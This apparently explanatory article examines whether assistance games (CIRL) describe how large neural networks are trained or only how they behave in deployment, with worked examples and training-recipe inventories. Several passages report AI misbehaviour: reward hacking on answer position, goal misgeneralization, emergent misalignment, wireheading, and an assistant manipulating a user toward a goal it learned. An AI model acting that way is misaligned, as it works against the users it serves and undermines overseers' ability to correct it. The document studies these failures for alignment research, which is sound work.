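# Assistance games and how large neural networks learn what people want, in training and in deployment

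## What is an assistance game, and how is a large neural network trained?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant working toward a goal that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to find out what the person wants by watching, asking, or trying something and seeing whether the person objects. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the best-known version in 2016, with robots in mind.

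Large neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are trained in a way that looks quite different from an assistance game. Developers train them first on huge amounts of text, then on example answers, ratings and automatically checked exercises. Since at least 2021, researchers have argued over whether the assistance game describes any part of that training, or only how a finished assistant should treat its user.

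### Two players, one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game that now goes by the initials of their title, CIRL. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed in 2021 on the podcast AXRP, described it as the simplest base case of an assistance game, with one human and one assistant. Real situations can involve many people, and goals that change. The base case has these parts:

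- a set of states $s$, the ways the world can be;
- a set of actions $a_H$ for the human and another set $a_R$ for the assistant (the R stands for robot);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set of possible intents $\theta$, where an intent is whatever fixes what the human wants (papers also call it the goal or the reward parameters);
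- a reward function $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which scores what just happened in the light of the intent;
- a prior, meaning a probability for each combination of starting state and intent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance draws a starting state and an intent from the prior. The human sees the intent and the assistant does not, though both know the prior. At every step both act, observe each other's action and earn the same reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what has happened so far. The measure of how well a pair of policies does is its joint expected return:

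$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\right]$$

The average covers people's different intents as well as chance events in the world, so an assistant that serves one kind of person perfectly and everyone else badly gets a poor score.

This definition puts very few limits on what an intent can be. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play an assistance game in Minecraft, and their paper, *AssistanceZero*, suggests that in a coding task $\theta$ could be the set of tests that the finished program must pass. The definition also contains no bonus for teaching or learning. Both arise from the shared reward, because the human gains when the assistant understands her and the assistant has no other reward to pursue.

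### Why the robot should not want coffee

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behavior that scores highly on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function that the behavior seems to serve. A simple way to build a helpful machine would then be to have it watch a person, infer her reward function and maximize it.

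Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to teach a robot what a person wants. First, a robot that watches someone's morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) fixes this by making the human's reward the objective from the start, so the robot makes coffee for the human. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were learning from her. Someone who knows that a robot is learning will behave differently. She might explain the steps or show it where the spare coffee is, though neither is an efficient way to make one cup.

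Their example with office supplies illustrates this. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas if she acted as if alone she would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

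### How an action changes the assistant's belief

An assistant in such a game keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible intent, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$$

An intent gains probability to the extent that a person with that intent would have been likely to do what this person just did. The last factor is the human model, an assumption about how people with a given intent behave, and without one the rule cannot run. The usual choice is a noisily rational human, which Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, writes as

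$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a_H; \theta)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, so her behavior carries no information about what she wants. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always does what is best for her.

Suppose a user wants either A or B, equally likely at first, and reaches toward A. Reaching toward A is worth 1 to someone who wants A and 0 to someone who wants B, and the values are swapped for reaching toward B. If the assistant's human model has $\beta = 0.4$, the assistant expects a person who wants A to reach toward A about 60 percent of the time, so the gesture raises its probability that the user wants A from 50 to about 60 percent. With $\beta = 3.5$, the same gesture raises it to about 97 percent.

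Assuming a very rational human does not solve the problem, though. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot and a human who stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side next, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants the first shape puts a block at the side. A robot doing ordinary IRL assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would also have put a block there half the time. Its belief in the first shape therefore rises from $b$ to at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it assumes she is. If $b$ started below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape, and the human has no move that prevents this.

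The robot can get past this ceiling if the human teaches it. Suppose the human always starts with the top block when she wants the second shape, because only that choice is unambiguous, and the robot expects this. If she starts with a side block, the robot can then infer that she wants the first shape. But teaching depends on shared conventions. In a related game, where the human is still finding out which option is best, Hadfield-Menell showed that strategies built on pure communication can learn as well as possible, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her signals by a different scheme from the one she uses. Lazarski and Fisac reply to this kind of worry that a robot that treats actions as deliberate cues is at least more responsive to the human, even when its model of her is inaccurate. That seems right for their block task, but less obviously so where misreading a cue does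 damage.

### What remains when the human's policy is fixed

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because each player's best behavior depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL game reduces to a problem in which a single imaginary coordinator chooses both players' rules in advance. That problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of one decision-maker who acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. The coordinator has to specify what the human would do under every possible intent, so the number of options grows exponentially with the number of intents. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human already has full information. Their method also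 allows for humans who are not perfectly rational.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game in which the human and the assistant play many rounds and both learn as they go. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. Over time, the pair earns at least a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

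Most applied work simplifies the game by assuming a fixed policy for the human. The human then becomes part of the environment, and only the assistant has decisions to make. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting problem an assistance POMDP and credit the result to Rohin Shah and others in 2020. The human's intent is the hidden part of the state, and the human's actions are observations that give evidence about it. A solution is a best response, meaning the assistant policy that maximizes $J$ against that particular human policy. The assistant can choose its actions using only its current belief about the state, which summarizes the past.

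With this shortcut, the human in the model does not change strategy when the assistant does, so the two can no longer work out together how the human will teach the assistant. The solution is also optimal only for people who behave as the human model predicts.

### Asking or acting

The smallest interesting assistance POMDP contains one decision, whether to act now or ask first. The user wants either A or B, and the assistant gives A a 60% probability. The reward is +1 for doing what the user wants and −1 for doing the other. Asking subtracts $c$ from the reward, to account for the user's time and patience, and the user answers truthfully.

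Acting at once means doing A, which has an expected reward of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$. Asking always leads to the right action and gives a reward of $1 - c$, so asking is better whenever $c$ is below 0.8.

At 97/3, acting at once is worth $0.97 - 0.03 = 0.94$, and asking is better only if $c$ is below 0.06. In general, with probability $p$ on the likelier option, the assistant should ask when $c < 2(1-p)$. The right-hand side is the value of information, the amount the assistant expects to gain by learning the answer before acting. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents, which estimate the value of each candidate question and act once no question has a value greater than its cost. The same gesture could have led to either of the two beliefs in this example, so an assistant that overestimates how reliably people signal their wishes will also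 ask too rarely.

The value of asking also depends on how much a wrong action would lose. If it loses 10 instead of 1, acting on the 97/3 belief has an expected payoff of only 0.67, so a question is worth asking if it reduces the payoff by no more than 0.33. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow roughly this pattern, asking for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what full information would allow. The reliability of the answer matters too. If the user's reply is right only nine times in ten and a wrong action again loses 1, the question is still worth 0.6 at 60/40. At 97/3 it is worth nothing, because even a reply of "B" leaves the probability of A at about 78 percent, and the assistant would do A anyway.

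*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to conversation. Messages count as actions, intents are descriptions in ordinary language, and the reward is the value of the final result minus the trouble caused to the user. The user can also correct the assistant after it has acted, which changes when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants A and a 40% chance that she wants B. It does A without asking, and a mistake and its correction together reduce the reward by 0.5. Acting first is then worth $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so asking first is better only if it reduces the reward by less than 0.2. Without corrections, that limit was 0.8. Similar reasoning about uncertainty applies in the off-switch game, a variant in which the human can switch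 the robot off.

### The stages of a network's life

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training process is the search that sets the weights, and the trained network is the program that this search leaves behind. A statement can be true of one and false of the other. (Papers on training often write $\theta$ for the weights, which has nothing to do with a person's intent.)

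**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective as maximizing the probability that the network gives to each token in a huge collection of text, given the tokens before it. For the open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the collection includes web pages, mathematics, code and science. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training to prepare the network for reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, with a lot of mathematics and code. People with goals wrote much of the pretraining text, but they wrote it for other readers and the network's outputs during training never reach them, so no one in pretraining has the human's role in the assistance game.

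**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the network on pairs of requests and good replies, about 2.9 million examples in the case of Instella-MoE. The computation is the same as in pretraining, except that the network is scored only on predicting the reply, not the request. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists this rule in the recipe for the open model OLMo 2. A request may well record a real person's wish, but the exchange ended before training began, so the network cannot ask the person who made the request any questions. It is like the passive observer in IRL, except that it copies the behavior without an explicit step of inferring what the behavior was for.

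**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses people's judgments to train the network. Annotators compare replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the network toward replies that the second model scores highly. Some developers skip the second model and adjust the network directly on pairs of better and worse replies. Instella-MoE was trained on 150,000 such pairs, far fewer than its fine-tuning examples. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that crowd workers contribute to its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. But annotators often grade replies to requests that other people made, and they are usually no longer involved when the network is optimized against the predicted ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues object that annotators can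 be fooled into approving of unhelpful replies, and that rating replies one at a time discourages the network from asking questions.

In **reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards**, the network makes several attempts at a task, a program rather than a judge checks each one, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. One setup in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses 14 kinds of automatically checked environment, including code generation, tool use and instruction following. Each training step takes 256 prompts with 16 attempts apiece. The developers kept only prompts on which some attempts succeed and others fail, because the method learns from differences in success between attempts at the same task. Someone wrote the tasks and checks beforehand, and if a set of tests can count as an intent, a coding exercise with hidden tests has a hidden $\theta$.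 But the exercise lacks the other player, who knows $\theta$ and whose words or actions could reveal it, so the network has to guess whatever the prompt leaves open.

**Deployment** is the stage where people use the finished network. The network now talks with a user who has her own goal and can answer questions and object to mistakes, though both take her time and effort. The weights normally stay fixed during the conversation, so the network can learn about her only from the text in front of it. How it handles an ambiguous request depends on habits it formed in the earlier stages, when it mostly had nobody to ask.

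## Does the framework apply to training, or only to deployment?

The statement that assistance games apply to training can mean at least three different things:

- The assistance game describes how developers interact with the system they are building. The developers are the human player, and they convey what they want by choosing data, labels and rewards.
- The assistance game supplies a training objective. Developers put the network into many games with real or simulated people and adjust its weights to raise the joint expected return $J$.
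- The assistance game describes how the trained network reasons. The network keeps something like a belief about the user's intent, revises it as she speaks or acts, and chooses its own actions accordingly.

Any of these can be true without the others. A developer who chooses labels carefully is communicating a goal, but the network may learn only to copy the labels. Training on assistance games could produce a network with fixed behaviors that happen to earn a high return in those games. And a network that was never trained on such games might still have learned from text how a good waiter or doctor asks before acting.

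### Developers as the human player

Hadfield-Menell's case, in the 2021 AXRP interview, is mainly about how developers interact with their systems. The usual mathematics of AI starts from a given objective, but someone has to choose that objective, check the resulting behavior and revise the setup when the behavior is wrong. Hadfield-Menell wants the mathematical model to include this work. "We are the humans in this assistance game," he said of people who try to express their goals to increasingly advanced systems.

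On this view, labels and rewards are languages for expressing goals. Hadfield-Menell thinks labels work well for sorting images, because many people with little training can write them cheaply and optimizing for them tends to produce good behavior. But what developers express is always incomplete, because a finished system needs a response to every input it could get and nobody can think through all of those beforehand. He therefore distinguishes normative information, which concerns how to value outcomes, from information about how the world will unfold. He suspects that much of the worry about extreme risk comes from an imbalance between the two, because systems can learn a great deal about the world from data but people can tell them only a little about what they want.

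His other argument is that training does not really end. He said that people collect data, stop, and run the result on a test set only in academic work, while companies keep collecting data and adjusting their systems. Facebook, for example, measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. It takes a long time for someone to notice the omission, find a way to measure regret and build that measurement into the system. He thinks search engines do better, partly because the companies pay human raters to judge the results.

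Hadfield-Menell was more cautious about using assistance games to build AI, and called them "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such a system would have to track its uncertainty about goals by Bayesian inference, and he thought the inference methods of 2021 could not do this for systems capable enough to be that dangerous. He expected benefits for ordinary products, and thought researchers could use the theory to decide what to work on, above all better estimates of uncertainty about what people want.

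This is a good description of what developers do, but ordinary training does not do what an assistant would do in response. An assistant that received a dataset $D$ would treat it as evidence about the developer's intent:

$$b(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta)\, \pi_H(D \mid \theta)$$

An assistant in an assistance game would treat the dataset as evidence of what the developers want, considering what someone with each possible intent would have been likely to put into it. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that minimize a loss $L(w; D)$, which treats every label in the dataset $D$ as correct. If an annotator makes a mistake, training adjusts the network toward the mistake. The developers therefore fill the human's role, but nothing in a standard training run fills the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell's earlier work on inverse reward design does treat a written reward function as evidence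 of what its designer wants.

### Training runs without people

Shah, who was working at DeepMind, summarized the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research, and gave his opinion. He liked assistance games as a tool for thinking about how large neural networks should behave at deployment. He also shared Hadfield-Menell's interest in where normative information comes from. For example, he often asked himself how a system could come to know that wireheading (seizing its reward signal instead of doing the task) is bad. But he was less sure what guidance the framework gives about training, where he expected people to be absent or to appear in only a small part of the data.

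Shah and Hadfield-Menell were partly talking about different timescales. Shah's description fits a single training run. In the reinforcement learning setup described earlier, an automatic check scores all 4,096 attempts in a training step, and the weights change without anyone reading the attempts. But people wrote the tasks and the checks, and they will look at the trained network and decide what to change before the next run. Over months, developers and the system take turns, much as Hadfield-Menell described.

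So Shah's point does not refute Hadfield-Menell's description of development, but it does limit how useful that description is. The search changes the weights many times between human decisions, and knowing that they are players in a game does not tell developers what to reward in a coding exercise that has no user. The absence of people matters more if the assistance game is supposed to supply the training objective, because $J$ needs a human who has an intent and acts on it. Even then, the absence is only a feature of current practice, since developers could add real or simulated users to the exercises.

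### A search over programs

In 2022 Shah gave a more basic reason for his not working on assistance games. If programmers wrote an AI system's planning procedure by hand, they could make it maintain a belief about people's intents and account for its uncertainty when planning. Deep learning instead searches over possible programs for one that performs well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. The safety expected from assistance games would require that program itself to stay uncertain about what people want and learn by observing them. But developers can constrain only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason like the assistant in CIRL.

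This argument is about how the trained network reasons, and it applies even if a real person takes part in every training episode. Developers could train on assistance games this way and still not know which kind of program they had found.

The general form of the problem is called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say it occurs when a network stays competent in new situations but its behavior there fits an unintended goal. This definition does not require the network to represent goals internally in any particular way. They consider two settings of a network's weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that both do well on the training data but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of the network's design and the training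 algorithm to favor some solutions over others.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the best-known example, which comes from a video game. An agent earns a reward only when it collects a coin, but during training the coin is always at the end of the level. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, and it keeps doing so when researchers put the coin somewhere else. The reward is correct, but the training levels give the agent no way to distinguish collecting the coin from reaching the end.

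In one experiment, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when there were none, as in $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to give the result once it knew all the values.

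The assistant described earlier, which asks only when the value of information outweighs the burden of asking, would never ask "What's 6?" because no reply could change the answer. Gopher behaved as though the task was to ask at least one question and then answer, a rule that fit all ten examples. The researchers designed the task to bring out this failure, and Gopher learned the task from a prompt rather than from changes to its weights, so the result cannot show how common such failures are. But it shows why good questions during training are weak evidence that a network asks because it is uncertain.

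Another experiment involved a second player whose behavior reveals a hidden goal. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. In training, a partner bot often went ahead in the right order and never in a wrong one, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own penalties. An agent that treated the partner's path as evidence of the right order would have stopped trusting it after a few penalties.

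*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that greater ability does not necessarily help a system that plans using a model of the world and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world lets the system pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Newer evidence on misgeneralization

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to walk through mazes to a target object, such as a red cross. Some networks had one training stage, and others had a second stage with its own target. The main analysis covered 108 networks trained with only one object per maze. Brown and Young placed them in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object each network reached first.

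The networks' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though training had never rewarded such choices. For each network, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object and turned the scores into choice probabilities with the noisily rational formula that assistance games often use to model people. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs held out from the fitting.

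The networks also kept their preferences for features of the first target after the second stage, even if the second target lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, the preference for the second target's other feature was much weaker than it otherwise would have been. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. If language models are similar, habits from long stages without users might survive a later stage with users. This is still a conjecture, because the experiments used small networks in 8-by-8 mazes.

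*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports another case, this one in a language model. The researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions for which A was the correct label, and it learned to favor the answer's position, including on data outside the training set. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly on many others.

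With real products, it can be hard to tell whether developers conveyed the wrong goal or left it ambiguous. InstructGPT, an early language model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training mostly involved harmless questions, so "give an informative answer" fit the data as well as the intended goal did. But the annotators were instructed to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings on such questions were inconsistent.

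Hadfield-Menell's description of development covers both explanations, since developers can express a goal wrongly or incompletely. In an assistance game, the assistant would keep some probability on each reading of an incomplete instruction and could ask which one was right. But training selects one program that fits, and that program may not represent the alternatives at all.

Developers can reduce the problem with more varied training. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included quiet periods, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. But developers have to anticipate which differences will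 matter.

Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping many programs that fit the training data and consulting a person whenever the programs disagree. This applies the idea behind assistance games to uncertainty over programs instead of intents. It takes a lot of computation. Requiring every program to agree can also make the system too cautious, while averaging over the programs makes the result depend heavily on each one's initial weight.

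Brown and Young built a simple model that uses a network's training history to predict its choices in unfamiliar mazes. Its predictions were good even for types of training it had not seen. If something similar worked for language models, developers could better predict which program training was likely to produce. That would somewhat weaken Shah's argument, much of which depends on how little developers can foresee.

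### Russell's view of language models

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who advised Hadfield-Menell's doctoral work, is more specific about what he expects the search to find. In his talk *AI* (Russell, 2024), he argued that a network trained to imitate people will probably acquire goals like theirs, because goals are part of the simplest explanation of how people behave. The network would then pursue those goals for itself rather than help people achieve them. He called this "a fundamental mistake" and gave the example of chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them.

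This is the problem of the robot that wants coffee for itself, on a much larger scale. But imitating human text is weaker evidence that a network has acquired human goals than Russell suggests. The text comes from millions of people with conflicting goals, and a network could predict a lovesick character's next words without adopting the character's goal in other conversations. Later training also changes how the network behaves.

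Russell's worry does highlight that a system can know what the user wants without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant knows that she prefers video calls but still tries to talk her into a restaurant, because "book a restaurant" is the goal it learned. An assistance game rules this out by definition, because the assistant and the user share a reward. In a trained network, the search might or might not produce an assistant that acts on what it knows about the user's preferences.

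Russell would rather use assistance games as the objective and build systems from parts that people understand well enough to prove things about. This approach avoids Shah's objection about search because it does without the search, or at least without its opaque results. In the 2024 talk, Russell compared the present approach to breeding ever larger birds to carry passengers, then failing to convince the regulator that the birds will not eat the passengers. Russell admitted that the alternative was not ready, and that nobody should yet give up ChatGPT for an assistance-game system.

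Russell had not softened his position by October 2026, when he commented on OpenAI's recent decision not to release a model planned as GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that its goals did not match human interests. He called it an unattainable goal to build machines that are perfectly aligned and know exactly what people want, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. Like Hadfield-Menell, he expects people to keep correcting systems after the first training.

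### Does uncertainty only restate the problem?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made an objection that doesn't depend on neural networks. With an assistance game, developers don't have to write down what people want, but they still have to write down a rule for learning it. Ngo argued that finding a rule that leads to a good goal is just the old problem of specifying a good goal, and that the AI's uncertainty about what people want distracts from this.

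Suppose an assistant is helping to clear a table and must learn whether a person wants to keep the cup or the plate. Under one model of human behavior, people reach 60 percent of the time toward the thing they want to keep, and under another, they reach 60 percent of the time toward the thing they want gone. The person reaches toward the cup 60 times out of 100. Starting from even odds, an assistant with the first model concludes that the odds are $(0.6/0.4)^{60-40} = 1.5^{20}$, or more than 3,000 to 1, that she wants to keep the cup. An assistant with the second model reaches the same odds in favor of the plate. If the assistant has the wrong model, more observations make it more confident in the wrong answer.

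Ngo is right that an assistant learns nothing about what people want from being uncertain, but uncertainty does change how it acts on what it has learned. The assistant with a 60/40 belief had good reason to ask, even at some loss, whereas a system whose goal is fixed at A never has a reason to ask. Uncertainty also lets people correct the assistant in other ways. An assistant that considers both explanations of the reaching could work out which is right when the person says "leave the cup, please," if it understands requests better than gestures.

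Shah has made a similar reply to critics of assistance games. He argued that any realistic assistant would learn from what people say as well as from what they do, and people can tell it that some outcomes are terrible. He compared the framework to the rocket equation, an exciting discovery for anyone who wanted to reach the Moon, even if 99 percent of the work remained. He also conceded that the margin for error might be narrow, because a slightly wrong model of humans could lead to a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful system might do great damage by pursuing it.

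The objection is most damaging to the assistance game as a training objective, because $J$ cannot be computed without some assumption about how people with a given intent behave. The same difficulty affects other methods, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also needs a human model, if only the assumption that people give higher ratings to what they really want. (Ngo's criticism also drew on a separate worry, that a system stops deferring to people once it has learned enough about them.)

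### Are assistance games irrelevant to deep learning?

A forum post said that assistance games were widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and cited Shah's reviews as support. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell for AXRP and was also one of Russell's students, replied that the reviews did not say this, and that one of them covered a paper applying deep reinforcement learning to a problem like CIRL. He added that a proposal can require a big change in how people do AI without being irrelevant to deep learning. Building helpful chatbots out of language models would have required such a change in 2016. In his view, CIRL-style methods can work with deep learning as well as anything else can.

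Shah agreed that the post had misrepresented him. He had worked with colleagues at Berkeley on solving assistance games with deep reinforcement learning. In his view, assistance games address what an AI system should do, and deep learning is one way of getting it to do something, so the two can be combined. He also observed that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude behave a lot like assistants. He counted this as a successful prediction, though he doubted that CIRL research did much to cause it. He thought that getting systems to do what they should was the more pressing problem, and worked mainly on that.

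Since then, Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues have used deep reinforcement learning to train an assistant on a Minecraft game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helped simulated humans with goals it had not met in training, and did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. This is direct evidence for Filan's side, because it shows that an assistance game can serve as a training objective for a neural network. Shah's worry about the search remains, because a good score with simulated people doesn't show what the network would do with a real person who behaves differently.

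## How much of the training data tells a network what people want?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant with simulated humans who each had a goal. Developers train chatbots and coding agents mostly on material in which nobody has a goal that the network is supposed to serve. Some of this material still contains a lot of normative information. But even when a page describes a person's wishes in detail, the training objective may give the network no credit for fulfilling them, so both the content of the data and the objective matter.

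### Norms in the pretraining text

Pretraining text is full of human judgment, in hotel complaints, apologies, advice to new parents, court rulings and arguments about films. To predict such text well, a network has to learn a lot about what people want. But the objective rewards only prediction. Suppose that on some forum, 70 percent of requests for help get a useful reply and 30 percent get an insult. The network minimizes its loss by giving the insult a probability of 30 percent. A network that gave nearly all the probability to the useful reply would be more pleasant but would have a much higher loss.

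Near the end of his AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that a large language model can have trillions of parameters, but people make only hundreds of decisions when selecting its data, a point he credited to Alex Hanna, then at Google Research. He thought this imbalance was part of why it is hard to get such models to produce the text people want. He granted that language carries plenty of normative information. But the network learns only that one piece of text tends to follow another, so it does not treat any of this information as an instruction. In his Alignment Newsletter summary, Shah left open whether the normative content of language makes up for the small number of decisions.

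Counting decisions understates how much they convey. Including Wikipedia is one decision, but it brings in years of arguments between editors about fairness and accuracy. Other decisions are much narrower. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how a team at the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open models. The team removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values and cut back on basic greetings. They also found that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 chat examples, and limited each character to ten. To choose between fine-tuned versions of the model, they looked at benchmark scores and then tried informal "vibe-test" questions. These are human judgments about how a model should behave, but there are few of them, and choosing one of four versions conveys at most two bits of information.

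People did not write all of the pretraining text, either. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained four of its six open models on a shared collection of 22 trillion tokens. The team's pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including worked mathematics, rewritten text and dialogue. The models that produced this text had learned from people, so it can still reflect human norms, but only indirectly.

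### An inventory of one recipe

The table shows what went into the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Stage | Amount | Who or what supplies the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | People who wrote web pages, papers and code for other readers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | Other language models, which wrote the replies |
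| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of replies | A rule that the larger model's reply is the better one |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Automatic checks for about 80 percent, a model acting as judge for the rest |

Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model had two more training stages, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one on 100 billion tokens that included many long documents.

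The fine-tuning data include requests from real people. WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, and OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, supply 82,856 of the prompts, or just under 4 percent, compared with about a third from a single collection of mathematics problems. But another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the replies to the chat prompts. The people who made the requests never saw the replies that Olmo 3 learned to copy, so the data don't show whether those replies would have satisfied them.

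The preference data involve people even less. Developers have mostly used preference tuning to bring models closer to human values, but Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve reasoning. For each prompt, they took one reply from a model with 32 billion parameters and another from a model with 0.6 billion, and trained Olmo 3 to favor the first. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the larger model's replies had made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' replies made it better. Olmo 3 can learn from these pairs that competent replies are better than incompetent ones, but not which of two competent replies would suit a particular person.

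Pretraining took about 47 of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and everything after it took about nine. Ettinger and colleagues then continued reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. That extra run used about 12 percent as much GPU time as the main pretraining stage, and no person rated any of the replies in it.

### How far away the human judgments are

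*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers post-trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, without any new human annotation. They fine-tuned it on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, and 18 percent of those examples were general chat. The reinforcement learning stages included 121,161 prompts in mathematics, science and puzzles, 29,405 in programming and about 27,000 in instruction following.

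The last stage is called RLHF, though no person rated the network's replies. Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between replies. They trained on the prompts alone and used the comparisons only to study the dataset. A public reward model scored the new replies, so human judgments could influence the network only through what that model had learned from its own training data, which concerned other replies.

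NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses human judgments more directly. Its reward model learned from 82,000 pairs of replies, about 50,000 of them from two public collections of human annotations. The developers generated others by having a weaker model write the good reply and a stronger model write the bad one, for example by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. This reverses the Olmo 3 method and keeps the pairs from being too easy to tell apart.

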